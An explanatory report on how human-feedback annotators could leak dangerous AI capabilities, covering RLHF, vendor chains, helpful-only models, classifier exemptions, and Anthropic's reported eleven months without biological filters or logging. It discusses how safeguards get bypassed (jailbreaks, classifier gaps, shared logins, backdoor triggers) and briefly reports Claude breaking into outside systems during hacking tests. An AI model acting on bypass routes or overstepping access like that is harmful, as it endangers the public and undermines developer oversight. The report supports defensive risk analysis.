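# Human feedback annotators as a route for dangerous AI capabilities to leak

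## Who gives human feedback to AI models, and how does the work run?

Human feedback annotators are people paid to write prompts for AI models, hold conversations with them, or judge their answers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use the results to train and test the language models behind their chatbots. There are tens of thousands of annotators, and most work through outside companies.

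Annotators sometimes work with models that the public cannot yet use, or that run without the safeguards on public versions. A malicious or careless annotator could take dangerous information from a model, such as advice on making a biological weapon, or give someone else access to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its human feedback platforms, the software annotators use to access its models, had run for eleven months without the filters meant to block such advice.

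### The training loop

Much of this work grew out of one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newly built language model has learned to continue the kind of text found on the web, which doesn't make it good at answering questions. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could apply, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. RLHF turns many such judgements into a training signal. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and using the reward model to train the original model.

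Suppose the prompt is a question about how to keep a basil plant alive on a kitchen windowsill. The system samples two answers from the model, which differ because sampling involves chance. Answer A recommends watering when the top of the soil feels dry and choosing the sunniest window. Answer B, which is longer and more cheerful, recommends a generous watering every morning and a shady corner. The annotator picks A, and the platform stores the prompt, both answers and the choice.

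The reward model is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. Training adjusts it until its numbers reproduce the annotators' choices as closely as possible. A common formula turns the scores of the two answers, s(A) and s(B), into a predicted probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.9, the formula gives only a 38% chance that the annotator picks A. The annotator did pick A, so the training penalty (the negative logarithm of that probability) is high, at 0.97. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. When the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, the predicted chance is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. After many comparisons on many subjects, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

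In the last step, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The process then repeats with new answers from the improved model. Annotators therefore often work with a model before its release, because the developer wants judgements on the version in training rather than the one already on sale.

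Comparisons alone have limits. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that, more than a year earlier, people in the industry worried that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed marking criteria for other fields, so that a model's financial analysis or advertising copy can also be scored. Lawyers and doctors now do work that once went mainly to general raters.

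### Kinds of annotation work

The risk of leakage depends most on who chooses the subject of an annotation task. An annotator who rates fixed answers is given a prompt and candidate answers, and ranks the answers or scores them against a list of criteria. This annotator could see dangerous text only if somebody else had already asked for it.

In open-ended conversation, the annotator types whatever comes to mind, reads the reply, and carries on. Casper and colleagues cite an early Anthropic project that let evaluators discuss anything with the model. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations.

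Some annotators also write the model's answers. The 凤凰网 feature follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a long list of criteria for what made it ideal, and a single task took hours. This work may need little contact with an unreleased model, although annotators looking for a question the model gets wrong have to test it on the model.

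Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. It is the one job in which an annotator has a legitimate reason to ask for dangerous content and to keep rephrasing the request until the model complies. Someone reading only the transcript would struggle to tell a diligent red-teamer from a person with bad intentions.

Annotators also review real users' conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that contractors read and rate ChatGPT users' chats, some of which contain personal information. Katya's second job was similar, and many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but allows some access on personalisation projects. Reviewing old chats raises obvious privacy concerns, but it doesn't require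 live access to a model.

### From developer to contractor

An AI developer typically gets human feedback through a data vendor, which uses contractors as annotators. The developer decides what data it needs and pays the vendor. The vendor recruits the annotators, signs contracts with them, pays them by the hour or the task, and removes them if it is unhappy with their work. The developer may never deal with individual annotators, and the annotators may not know who the developer is.

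Katya's experience shows how long the chain can get. She saw a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm named Crossing Hurdles, which led to a page run by Mercor, a large San Francisco vendor. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera about her CV. Mercor's offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Managers then added her to a Slack channel, where they referred to the developer only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. The next offer left her 45 minutes between signing the contract and joining an induction call on a Sunday evening.

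Other contractors often handle day-to-day supervision. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents from OpenAI projects in which some contractors check the work of others and watch for people who have had a chatbot do the job for them. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing this. These checks are for data quality, so reviewers look for repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work, not for people collecting dangerous answers.

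Developers disclose little about these arrangements. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment by the Stanford research centre CRFM of what the company makes public, Anthropic mentions internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and treats the rest as proprietary. The company does say that workers on outside platforms carry out adversarial testing (red-teaming) as well as preference selection and safety evaluation. Its standard contract holds vendors to wellbeing standards for crowd workers.

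Vendors also serve competing developers. Mercor places experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. A weakness in one vendor's recruitment could therefore affect several developers.

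### Size, pay and location of the workforce

No one publishes a count of the whole workforce, and the partial figures measure different things. The Anthropic figure of about 50,000 covers everyone with access over eleven months. According to an internal OpenAI document that Cox found, projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor pays about 30,000 people, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts its total payments at more than $4 million a day. These figures cannot be added together, because Mercor's contractors also work for OpenAI and Anthropic, and some people take jobs from several vendors.

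If Mercor pays at that rate all week, the average comes to roughly $930 per contractor, or about twenty hours' work at $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that Katya saw. Hourly rates vary widely. The top of the range is $1,000, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best-paying, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which is based on the vendors' public job boards. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work a person gets.

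At the lower end of the pay scale, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. They earned a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% were paid for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance. The survey comes from a trade union and an advocacy group, and its sample is small for such a varied workforce. It also includes people who rate search results, who may have little contact with frontier models.

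Annotators' locations are the hardest detail to establish. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI paper in which about half the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, but that group was small and the work has changed since. Vendors now recruit heavily among professionals in rich countries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people between corporate jobs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second income, and recent holders of advanced degrees. Stanford CRFM assesses whether developers name any country that accounts for at least a quarter of their data workers, and Anthropic names none.

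These working conditions matter for security because a part-time contractor who does not know the client's name, and whose project may end without notice, has less to lose by misusing access than an employee who risks a career and a salary. None of the pay figures show that poorly paid annotators are more likely to misuse a model, and most presumably just want steadier work.

### The protections a public user meets

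Refusal training is one of the two main protections against dangerous answers for someone using a chatbot at home. In the comparison step, annotators mark a refusal as better than, say, instructions for a nerve agent. The reward model learns that preference, and further training makes the model more likely to refuse. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so it is present wherever the developer runs the model. But Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that RLHF had not made models robust to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

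A blocking classifier is a system separate from the model that reads the prompt or the answer and stops the exchange if it classifies the content as dangerous. Anthropic first deployed models with such classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) warns users that real-time safeguards may block or limit some outputs. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but runs behind broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is open only by invitation. An engineer can therefore switch off a classifier for some traffic without changing the model, and the user might not notice until they ask for something it would have blocked.

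Developers also monitor conversations after the model has replied. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation immediately after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Monitoring can lead to a ban or an investigation, but the person may already have read the answer by then.

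A helpful-only model is one that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers make these models for testing, because refusals would keep testers from measuring, for example, how much a model could help a poisoner. If the developer adds a classifier to a helpful-only model, that is the only remaining barrier to a dangerous answer. Without a classifier, the only limit is the model's ability.

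### What capability leakage means

Capability leakage occurs when people whom the developer meant to exclude get dangerous help from a model, or access to the model itself. It differs from sabotage of the training data, in which annotators harm the model. One contractor told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers to damage the models, and Casper and colleagues describe how a malicious annotator might plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Neither act gives anyone dangerous knowledge, but the contractor's sabotage shows that some annotators work against the developer's interests.

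In the simplest form of leakage, an annotator asks a question and learns something dangerous from the model's answer. No file has to leave the platform, and monitoring software on a laptop would not prevent the annotator from remembering the answer or photographing the screen.

An annotator might also leak access to the model by sharing a login, selling an account, or typing questions for someone else. This could be worse than leaking a single dangerous answer, because the outsider can ask follow-up questions when a plan runs into problems. It also defeats any check the vendor made on the annotator, since a different person is now using the model.

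Finally, an annotator can disclose secret information about a model or its safeguards. Cox's reports draw on internal documents and interviews with contractors who had no permission to talk to the press, so confidentiality rules do not stop everyone from talking. Those disclosures concerned working practices and users' privacy, not dangerous capabilities. But annotators could also leak details more useful to an attacker, such as which platform runs without a classifier or which phrasing gets past a refusal.

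## What can annotators reach that the public cannot?

An annotator's access can lack any of the protections that apply to public users, and it can include material that customers never see. A project may involve one or more of the differences below.

| Extra access | Why the work may need it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release model | Training needs judgements on the version under development | Abilities no customer has yet, and trade secrets |
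| Model with weak or no refusals | Early versions have not learned to refuse, and testers want to measure a model's full ability | Direct answers to harmful questions |
| No blocking classifier | A blocked answer tells the annotator nothing about how the model itself behaves | Dangerous answers to anyone who can get past the model's refusals |
| No logs for safety reviewers | Hardly any task needs this | Repeated misuse that nobody notices |
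| Open-ended conversation | Fixed questions miss problems that nobody foresaw | Advice on a subject the annotator chooses, with follow-up questions |
| Rejected answers | A comparison needs at least two answers | Answers the developer intends to train away |
| Other people's attack transcripts | Researchers need labelled examples of attacks to build defences | Prompts that get past safeguards |
| Real users' conversations | Invented prompts differ from what people actually ask | Personal information, and occasionally someone else's dangerous question |

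How much dangerous help an annotator can get depends more on the combination of rows than on any single one. A pre-release model that refuses dangerous requests and runs behind a classifier gives an annotator little such help. If the developer removes the classifier and lets the annotator choose the subject, only the model's refusals prevent the annotator from getting that help.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

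An early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), combined several kinds of extra access. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks) and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

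The researchers told workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and suggested some topics, but left the choice open. Workers wrote a short plan of attack and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. After each message they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The workers talked to four types of model, each in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The plain model had no safety measure and was given only one sample conversation to show it how an assistant talks. The prompted model was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The rejection-sampling version generated 16 replies and showed workers the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth type was trained with RLHF. The researchers assigned models at random and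 did not tell workers which one they had.

Workers made 38,961 attacks in total. The published counts add up to 5,152 attacks (13%) against plain models and 21,957 (56%) against prompted ones, so about 70% of the attacks reached models that had not yet learned anything from human judgements of harm. People had to see harmful answers before the researchers could train models to avoid them, because the researchers used comparisons from the largest prompted model to train the scoring model, and then used the scoring model to build the two safer versions.

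The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. Prompted models were not significantly harder to attack than plain ones, so most of the workers' attacks met little resistance. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers.

The researchers did not know what expertise the workers had. They collected the attacks anonymously, so they could not link an attack to its writer's answers in the demographic survey. About 50 people made around 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. A small group the researchers knew little about therefore had long practice at getting harmful answers out of models with few protections.

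The danger was probably small at the time. Ganguli and colleagues found harmful outputs ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice, and their models were far weaker than today's. The same arrangement would be much riskier with a model that could guide someone through laboratory work.

The team then published every attack so that other researchers could study what successful attacks look like, automate red-teaming and train classifiers to recognise harm. They also hoped that openness would help developers agree on common standards. An appendix sets out the arguments for and against release. Attackers could study the successful prompts too, although a prompt becomes less useful once developers train against it. Anthropic has since become more guarded, and the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits information that could help people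 planning an attack.

### Pre-release models and OpenAI's access levels

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI decides, case by case, how much of an unfinished model to show invited outside experts. Depending on the project, OpenAI has given them a programming interface (API), the consumer product, or a feedback platform that shows several answers side by side. These experts are not ordinary annotators, but some of them work on similar software.

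The paper sets out four levels of access. The first and most open is a pre-release model, or a saved snapshot of one, without safety mitigations. Testers at this level can show OpenAI what the model can do without restraints, and may find unexpected risks. At the second level, the model has some protections, such as refusals. At the third, a pre-release model comes with protections in the surrounding system, but may still lack the enforcement and detection that apply to customers. The fourth is the released product.

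OpenAI chooses a level according to what it wants to learn. Findings about a model without mitigations may be obsolete once the developer adds them. Early snapshots are also harder to use and less helpful, and they generally do not show a model's full abilities. This makes leakage somewhat less worrying, because a raw snapshot may give poor advice even if it never refuses. A helpful-only model is a greater concern because the developer has trained it to follow instructions well.

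In comparing access levels, Ahmad and colleagues list disadvantages that concern how useful the results will be and what the access costs OpenAI to provide, not whether a tester might misuse the answers. They do mention intellectual property as a reason to keep some testing inside the company. They also point out that a chat window encourages exploration, whereas a data-labelling screen directs people to specific tasks. A developer can therefore reduce an annotator's freedom through the interface without changing the model.

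Anthropic gives some outside organisations pre-release models with reduced safeguards against hacking. After incidents in outside testing environments, it asked all these organisations to commit to a set of best practices, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The organisations are specialist testers, whose work would be difficult if the model refused to carry out attacks.

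Early access can also leak commercial secrets. After a few contractors accessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had probably not used it for biological weapons. thezvi was far more worried about distillation, which means training another model on Mythos Preview's answers. A distilled copy might have some of the original's dangerous abilities without any of its safeguards.

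### Models with reduced refusals

Anthropic makes a helpful-only variant of each production model it tests. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never overtly refused requests, with rare exceptions involving suicide methods and the handling of model weights. It seldom refused even when its system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, told it to. Anyone with access to this variant would not need a jailbreak, and an engineer could not make it safe just by adding an instruction.

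Anthropic uses these variants mainly to measure dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology. The results indicate how bad things could get if someone stole the model or found a very effective jailbreak. The variants also generate training data for classifiers and simulate knowledgeable users in automated tests. Anthropic does not list human annotation among the uses, and it says it does not generally use the variants for coding or ordinary advice.

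A public challenge gives some idea of how much more a helpful-only model reveals than a jailbroken one. Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early classifier. Graders awarded points for technical details. The successful jailbreaks scored an average of 4.8 across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for the helpful-only answers.

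This probably overstates the difference. Participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so they had no reason to extract more detail. The graders' points also came from details that recur in helpful-only answers, which favours the helpful-only model. The jailbreaks scored slightly higher on one question. Still, the comparison suggests someone with a helpful-only model gets fuller answers with much less work.

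The US government uses another reduced-refusal model, Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified settings. In tests, it complied significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Its users need a Secret or Top Secret clearance and access to isolated government networks.

An annotator might work with a model that has weak refusals even if it isn't labelled helpful-only. Models learn to refuse partly from annotators' judgments, so some annotators have to judge versions that have had little refusal training. Anthropic's 2022 study is the clearest documented case.

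### Exemptions from blocking classifiers

Some customers need to discuss subjects that a classifier would block. A vaccine researcher, for example, may ask about the same virus as someone planning an attack. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from certain classifier actions for organisations with which the company has an established relationship. The company first checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. It then monitors how the organisation uses the exemption and can switch the classifiers back on.

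By February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers. Claude Gov does not require classifiers, and Anthropic was willing to provide it to as many authorised users as it had capacity for, noting that millions of people hold the relevant clearances. All other exemptions covered a few hundred users. Anthropic stopped exempting whole large organisations in November 2025 and now exempts only employees who can show that they need it. It considered it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption, for instance by stealing a customer's login key.

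This count excluded annotators. About 50,000 people used Anthropic's feedback platforms without biological classifiers over roughly the same period, nearly five times the maximum number of commercial exemptions. Customers had to pass Anthropic's manual vetting for this access, while annotators got it through an outside vendor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

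The chemical weapons challenge also shows how much work a classifier can create for an attacker. Of the 339 participants who got past it on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four spent an average of 50 hours each on the task, and at least 33. The challenge used earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well customers' models are protected.

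An annotator on a platform without a classifier has only the model's refusals to overcome. Anthropic wrote in February that widely known universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a subject, could defeat the refusals of most current models. It also judged that a classifier outage in which the model answered harmful questions would be worse than a period when such a jailbreak was available. thezvi suspects that people who claim to have got around a classifier may have found a route where it does not run.

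Red-teaming doesn't always require this much freedom. In Anthropic's bug bounty programme, outside hackers try to defeat the classifiers, so the classifiers stay on. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and may use their accounts only to pursue eight set questions about biology. Anthropic can monitor those accounts, and it pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 hackers have taken part each month. The programme is a good way to test the classifiers, but developers can't use it to learn how the model behaves without them or which unforeseen subjects cause problems.

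### Conversations without safety logs

A feedback platform has to save prompts and answers because the developer is paying for them, but nobody necessarily checks them for misuse. The Next Web reported that on Anthropic's platforms, a setting intended for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. The transcripts still existed, but reviewers received no alerts and could find a dangerous conversation only by searching the raw text.

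It is hard to think of an annotation task that needs to be exempt from safety review. Annotators already know that the developer will read what they write, so a review doesn't take away any privacy they could reasonably expect. A red-teaming project would produce many false alarms, since dangerous requests are part of the job. The developer might want to keep these alarms out of its figures on customer misuse, but it could send them to a separate reviewer instead of discarding them.

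Customers may not be closely monitored either. In February Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" reviewing conversations after the fact as a protection against biological and chemical misuse, because it had not found the results actionable enough. Most customers still had a blocking classifier, but an annotator without one could get a dangerous answer that nobody stopped at the time or noticed afterwards.

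### Rejected answers and expert judgement

Comparing answers gives an annotator more chances to see a bad one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 5% of the time. If the platform shows n independent answers, the chance that at least one is dangerous is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is just under 10% with two answers and about 19% with four. Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies per turn partly to give their red-teamers twice as many chances to catch harmful behaviour. A customer can get a similar effect by asking the same question repeatedly, although a run of harmful requests may attract attention. Seeing rejected answers is therefore a modest advantage unless the annotator also controls the question.

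The annotators' expertise matters more. On the annotation platform Outlier, people with backgrounds in fields such as medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity judge whether a model has shared too much. Outlier's *What AI safety evaluation looks like* divides questions into benign, borderline and extreme. The model should answer benign questions fully, give general information on borderline ones but leave out details that could cause harm, and refuse extreme ones.

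An annotator judging a borderline answer has to recognise the detail that makes it dangerous. A chemist can do this far better than a general rater, but could also make better use of the detail. Hiring annotators who know less doesn't avoid the problem, because they would miss the answers that most need correcting.

### Project Lily

In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help OpenAI improve the model's replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the person seems to want. They then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT replies. The instruction guides that Cox saw cover topics such as making ChatGPT less sycophantic and discouraging it from presenting itself as human.

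Annotators' access mainly puts users' privacy at risk. Contractors do not see usernames, but a prompt sometimes comes with a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where the user may live. OpenAI uses a model to remove personal information from conversations but acknowledges that some gets through. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they told it. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

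Project Lily is a poor way for a contractor to get dangerous help. Users write the prompts, so a contractor who wanted advice on growing a pathogen would have to wait for a stranger to ask the right question. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and most of their questions are presumably harmless. None of the three steps lets the contractor ask the model a follow-up question.

Some leakage is still possible. A contractor might find a user's successful jailbreak and try it on the public product. Contractors are instructed to escalate conversations with potential safety concerns, but one who was looking for a jailbreak could copy it first. If some of the replies came from an unreleased model, contractors would also see its abilities before release.

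### Gaps in disclosure

These documents cover customers and invited experts in more detail than they cover annotators. Ahmad and colleagues describe access levels for specialists OpenAI selects, but not for the contractors on its annotation projects. Stanford CRFM lists human annotation among Anthropic's data sources, along with web crawling, licensed material, Anthropic's products and model-generated text. This confirms that annotators contribute to training, but doesn't show which models they use or what protections are in place. Outlier describes its safety work without naming a client or a model.

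All the direct evidence here concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may give annotators more access or less, and practice at two companies is a weak basis for guessing which. Even for Anthropic, the published figures do not divide the 50,000 people on its platforms by the kind of model they used. The total therefore counts someone who rated finished answers from a nearly complete model the same as a red-teamer with an early snapshot, who posed a much greater risk.

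## What did Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters show?

Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report: August 2026*, which covers events up to 15 July. The report gives the number of people involved, the number of exchanges and the results of a later search for misuse. These details are enough to estimate how much misuse the search could have missed.

The gap affected all traffic on the feedback platforms, according to The Next Web. The missing classifiers cover more than weapons instructions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a later version to allow more benign questions while still flagging harmful content and dual-use research, meaning legitimate biology that could also help an attacker. The 2025 versions may have flagged different content, but annotators could probably get answers to some advanced biology questions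 that the public product would have blocked.

### How one setting removed two safeguards

An internal flag, a software marker that determines how a system handles a request, switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic presumably had the flag because its researchers sometimes need to see how a model behaves without a classifier. Traffic from the feedback platforms also carried it, so outside annotators got an exemption intended for employees.

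The missing records probably explain why the gap lasted so long. Anthropic's later search flagged 1,197 high-risk transcripts from the period, or between three and four a day. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, a reviewer would have regularly seen dangerous exchanges that had not been blocked, and would probably have asked why. Because the flag also turned off the logging, the reviewers' queue looked the same as if no annotator had asked a dangerous question.

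Anthropic had planned for one safeguard to catch what another missed. The web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026, last updated in May) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and a search for jailbreaks after the fact. Anthropic would vet a partner more carefully if that partner needed looser safeguards.

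On the feedback platforms, a single flag turned off the real-time layer of safeguards, so its alerts never reached the later layers. Vetting did not make up for this, because Anthropic left it to the vendors and now concedes that many of them could not have stopped someone seeking help with a known biological weapon.

Anthropic discovered the problem only in April 2026, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The Next Web doesn't explain what led to the discovery or what engineers changed. Anthropic also received an outside tip that month about contractors who had obtained an API key, but The Next Web treats that as a separate incident. Anthropic disclosed the gap publicly about four months after finding it.

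### The scale of the access

The 50,000 or so people with access generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. If an exchange means one message and the model's reply, each person averaged about eight a day over the eleven months. Reading every exchange at one minute each would take one person more than a thousand working years, so any review had to rely mainly on software.

Use probably varied widely around the average. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, about 15% of the workers made around 80% of the attacks. If the same pattern held here, some 7,700 people would have averaged nearly 14,000 exchanges each, and everyone else about 630. This is only an illustration, since the two workforces did different jobs, but thousands of people likely used the models far more than the average.

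### What staff read

Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to scan every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reported the following figures.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Share | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% | None reported |
| Red-teaming outside those teams | 378 | 32% | 30, chosen at random |
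| Everything else | 62 | 5% | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 100% | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use. A classifier that also blocks dual-use research has a lower threshold than "clearly concerning", so a working one might have stopped some conversations that staff later judged acceptable.

Anthropic had good reason to read all 62 transcripts from ordinary annotation work, because those annotators had no obvious reason to ask about dangerous biology. It was much less thorough with the red-teaming transcripts, which are harder to judge because a malicious red-teamer's transcript can look like good work. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have been hired as a red-teamer at one of its vendors.

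The sample of 30 does limit how common visible misuse could have been. The Next Web's account implies, without quite stating, that staff drew it from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Suppose K of those 378 were concerning. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is:

P(none in sample) = C(378 − K, 30) / C(378, 30)

Here C(n, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 transcripts from n. If 10 of the transcripts were concerning, staff would have had a 43% chance of seeing none of them. With 34 concerning transcripts the chance is 5.2%, and with 35 it is 4.8%. So at the 95% confidence level, up to 34 of the red-teaming transcripts, or about one in eleven, could have been concerning. If staff drew the 30 from a larger pool, the possible number is higher.

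This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. But Anthropic could have removed this uncertainty by having one person read the other 348 transcripts, which would have taken about a week and a half at ten minutes each. It could also have compared each transcript with the project's instructions to see whether the annotator had kept asking for practical detail after the model had already failed the test.

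### What the scan may have missed

Every number so far concerns transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. Staff had no reason to open the rest, so they would not have found a dangerous conversation that the scan missed. The scan's catch rate, the share of harmful transcripts it flags, therefore matters more than the size of the sample. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, gives a catch rate.

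A simple model shows how much depends on it. Leave red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams aside, and assume that staff judged the 62 remaining transcripts correctly, so that the scan caught no real misuse in this group. If the scan has a catch rate of c, and each harmful transcript has the same independent chance of being flagged, the probability that it catches none of H harmful transcripts is:

P(none caught) = (1 − c)^H

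The largest H for which this probability is still at least 5% is the most misuse that could plausibly have gone unseen.

| Catch rate | Harmful transcripts that could exist with none caught |
|---|---|
| 94% | 1 |
| 78% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The review would be strong evidence that ordinary annotators did not misuse the models if the scanner were good, but very little evidence if it were poor.

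The first two rates in the table are those Zhang and colleagues reported for Claude's assessments of its own conversations. They show that a developer can measure a catch rate, but there are two reasons not to apply them to the Sonnet 5 scan.

First, Zhang and colleagues measured their method against another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems missed does not lower the score. Second, their method mistakenly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, while the Sonnet 5 scan flagged a far smaller share of all transcripts, harmful or not. If the average transcript contained ten exchanges, there were about 13 million transcripts, and the 1,197 it flagged were 0.009% of the total. Some of the difference must come from the subject, because Zhang and colleagues looked for many kinds of harm and the Sonnet 5 scan looked only for biological ones. But a scan that raises so few false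 alarms may have a strict threshold, and strict thresholds usually miss more harmful transcripts.

The Next Web describes a scan of what people typed but does not mention the models' answers. Anthropic's classifiers for customers check both. A question about growing a bacterium can look like coursework even when the answer goes well beyond a textbook, and a follow-up such as "why did that fail?" means little by itself.

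The independence assumption also overstates how well the review detects misuse. Someone who learns to phrase dangerous questions as routine laboratory problems may escape the scan every time, and a hundred of that person's transcripts would then be hardly more likely to be flagged than one.

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the open internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a whole set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material for the evaluation organisation METR.

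Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a useful test of a scanner, but four is a small sample. A scanner that catches only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time.

The biological review could use a similar test. Red-teamers had deliberately asked for dangerous biology in many transcripts, and project records should show which ones. The share that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough catch rate. This would probably overstate how often the review catches someone trying to hide, since red-teamers often ask openly, but it would be better than having no estimate.

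### The case that no harm resulted

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, based on the results of the review and the fact that most of the conversations were short. As ai.rud.is summarises the reasoning, a model gives meaningful help towards a biological weapon only through repeated use over weeks, because the work involves many steps and failures.

thezvi agrees that long use is probably more dangerous but doubts that short use is safe. A group might already have most of what it needs and be stuck on one or two problems, and a single good answer could then make a large difference. On this view, the danger of a conversation depends on what the person already knows, which a transcript may not show.

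Short conversations can also add up, because a person with thousands of exchanges could work on one project for months and start a new conversation for each question. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. According to ai.rud.is, it argues that someone developing a biological weapon may send requests that each look harmless and whose purpose becomes clear only when a reviewer sees them together.

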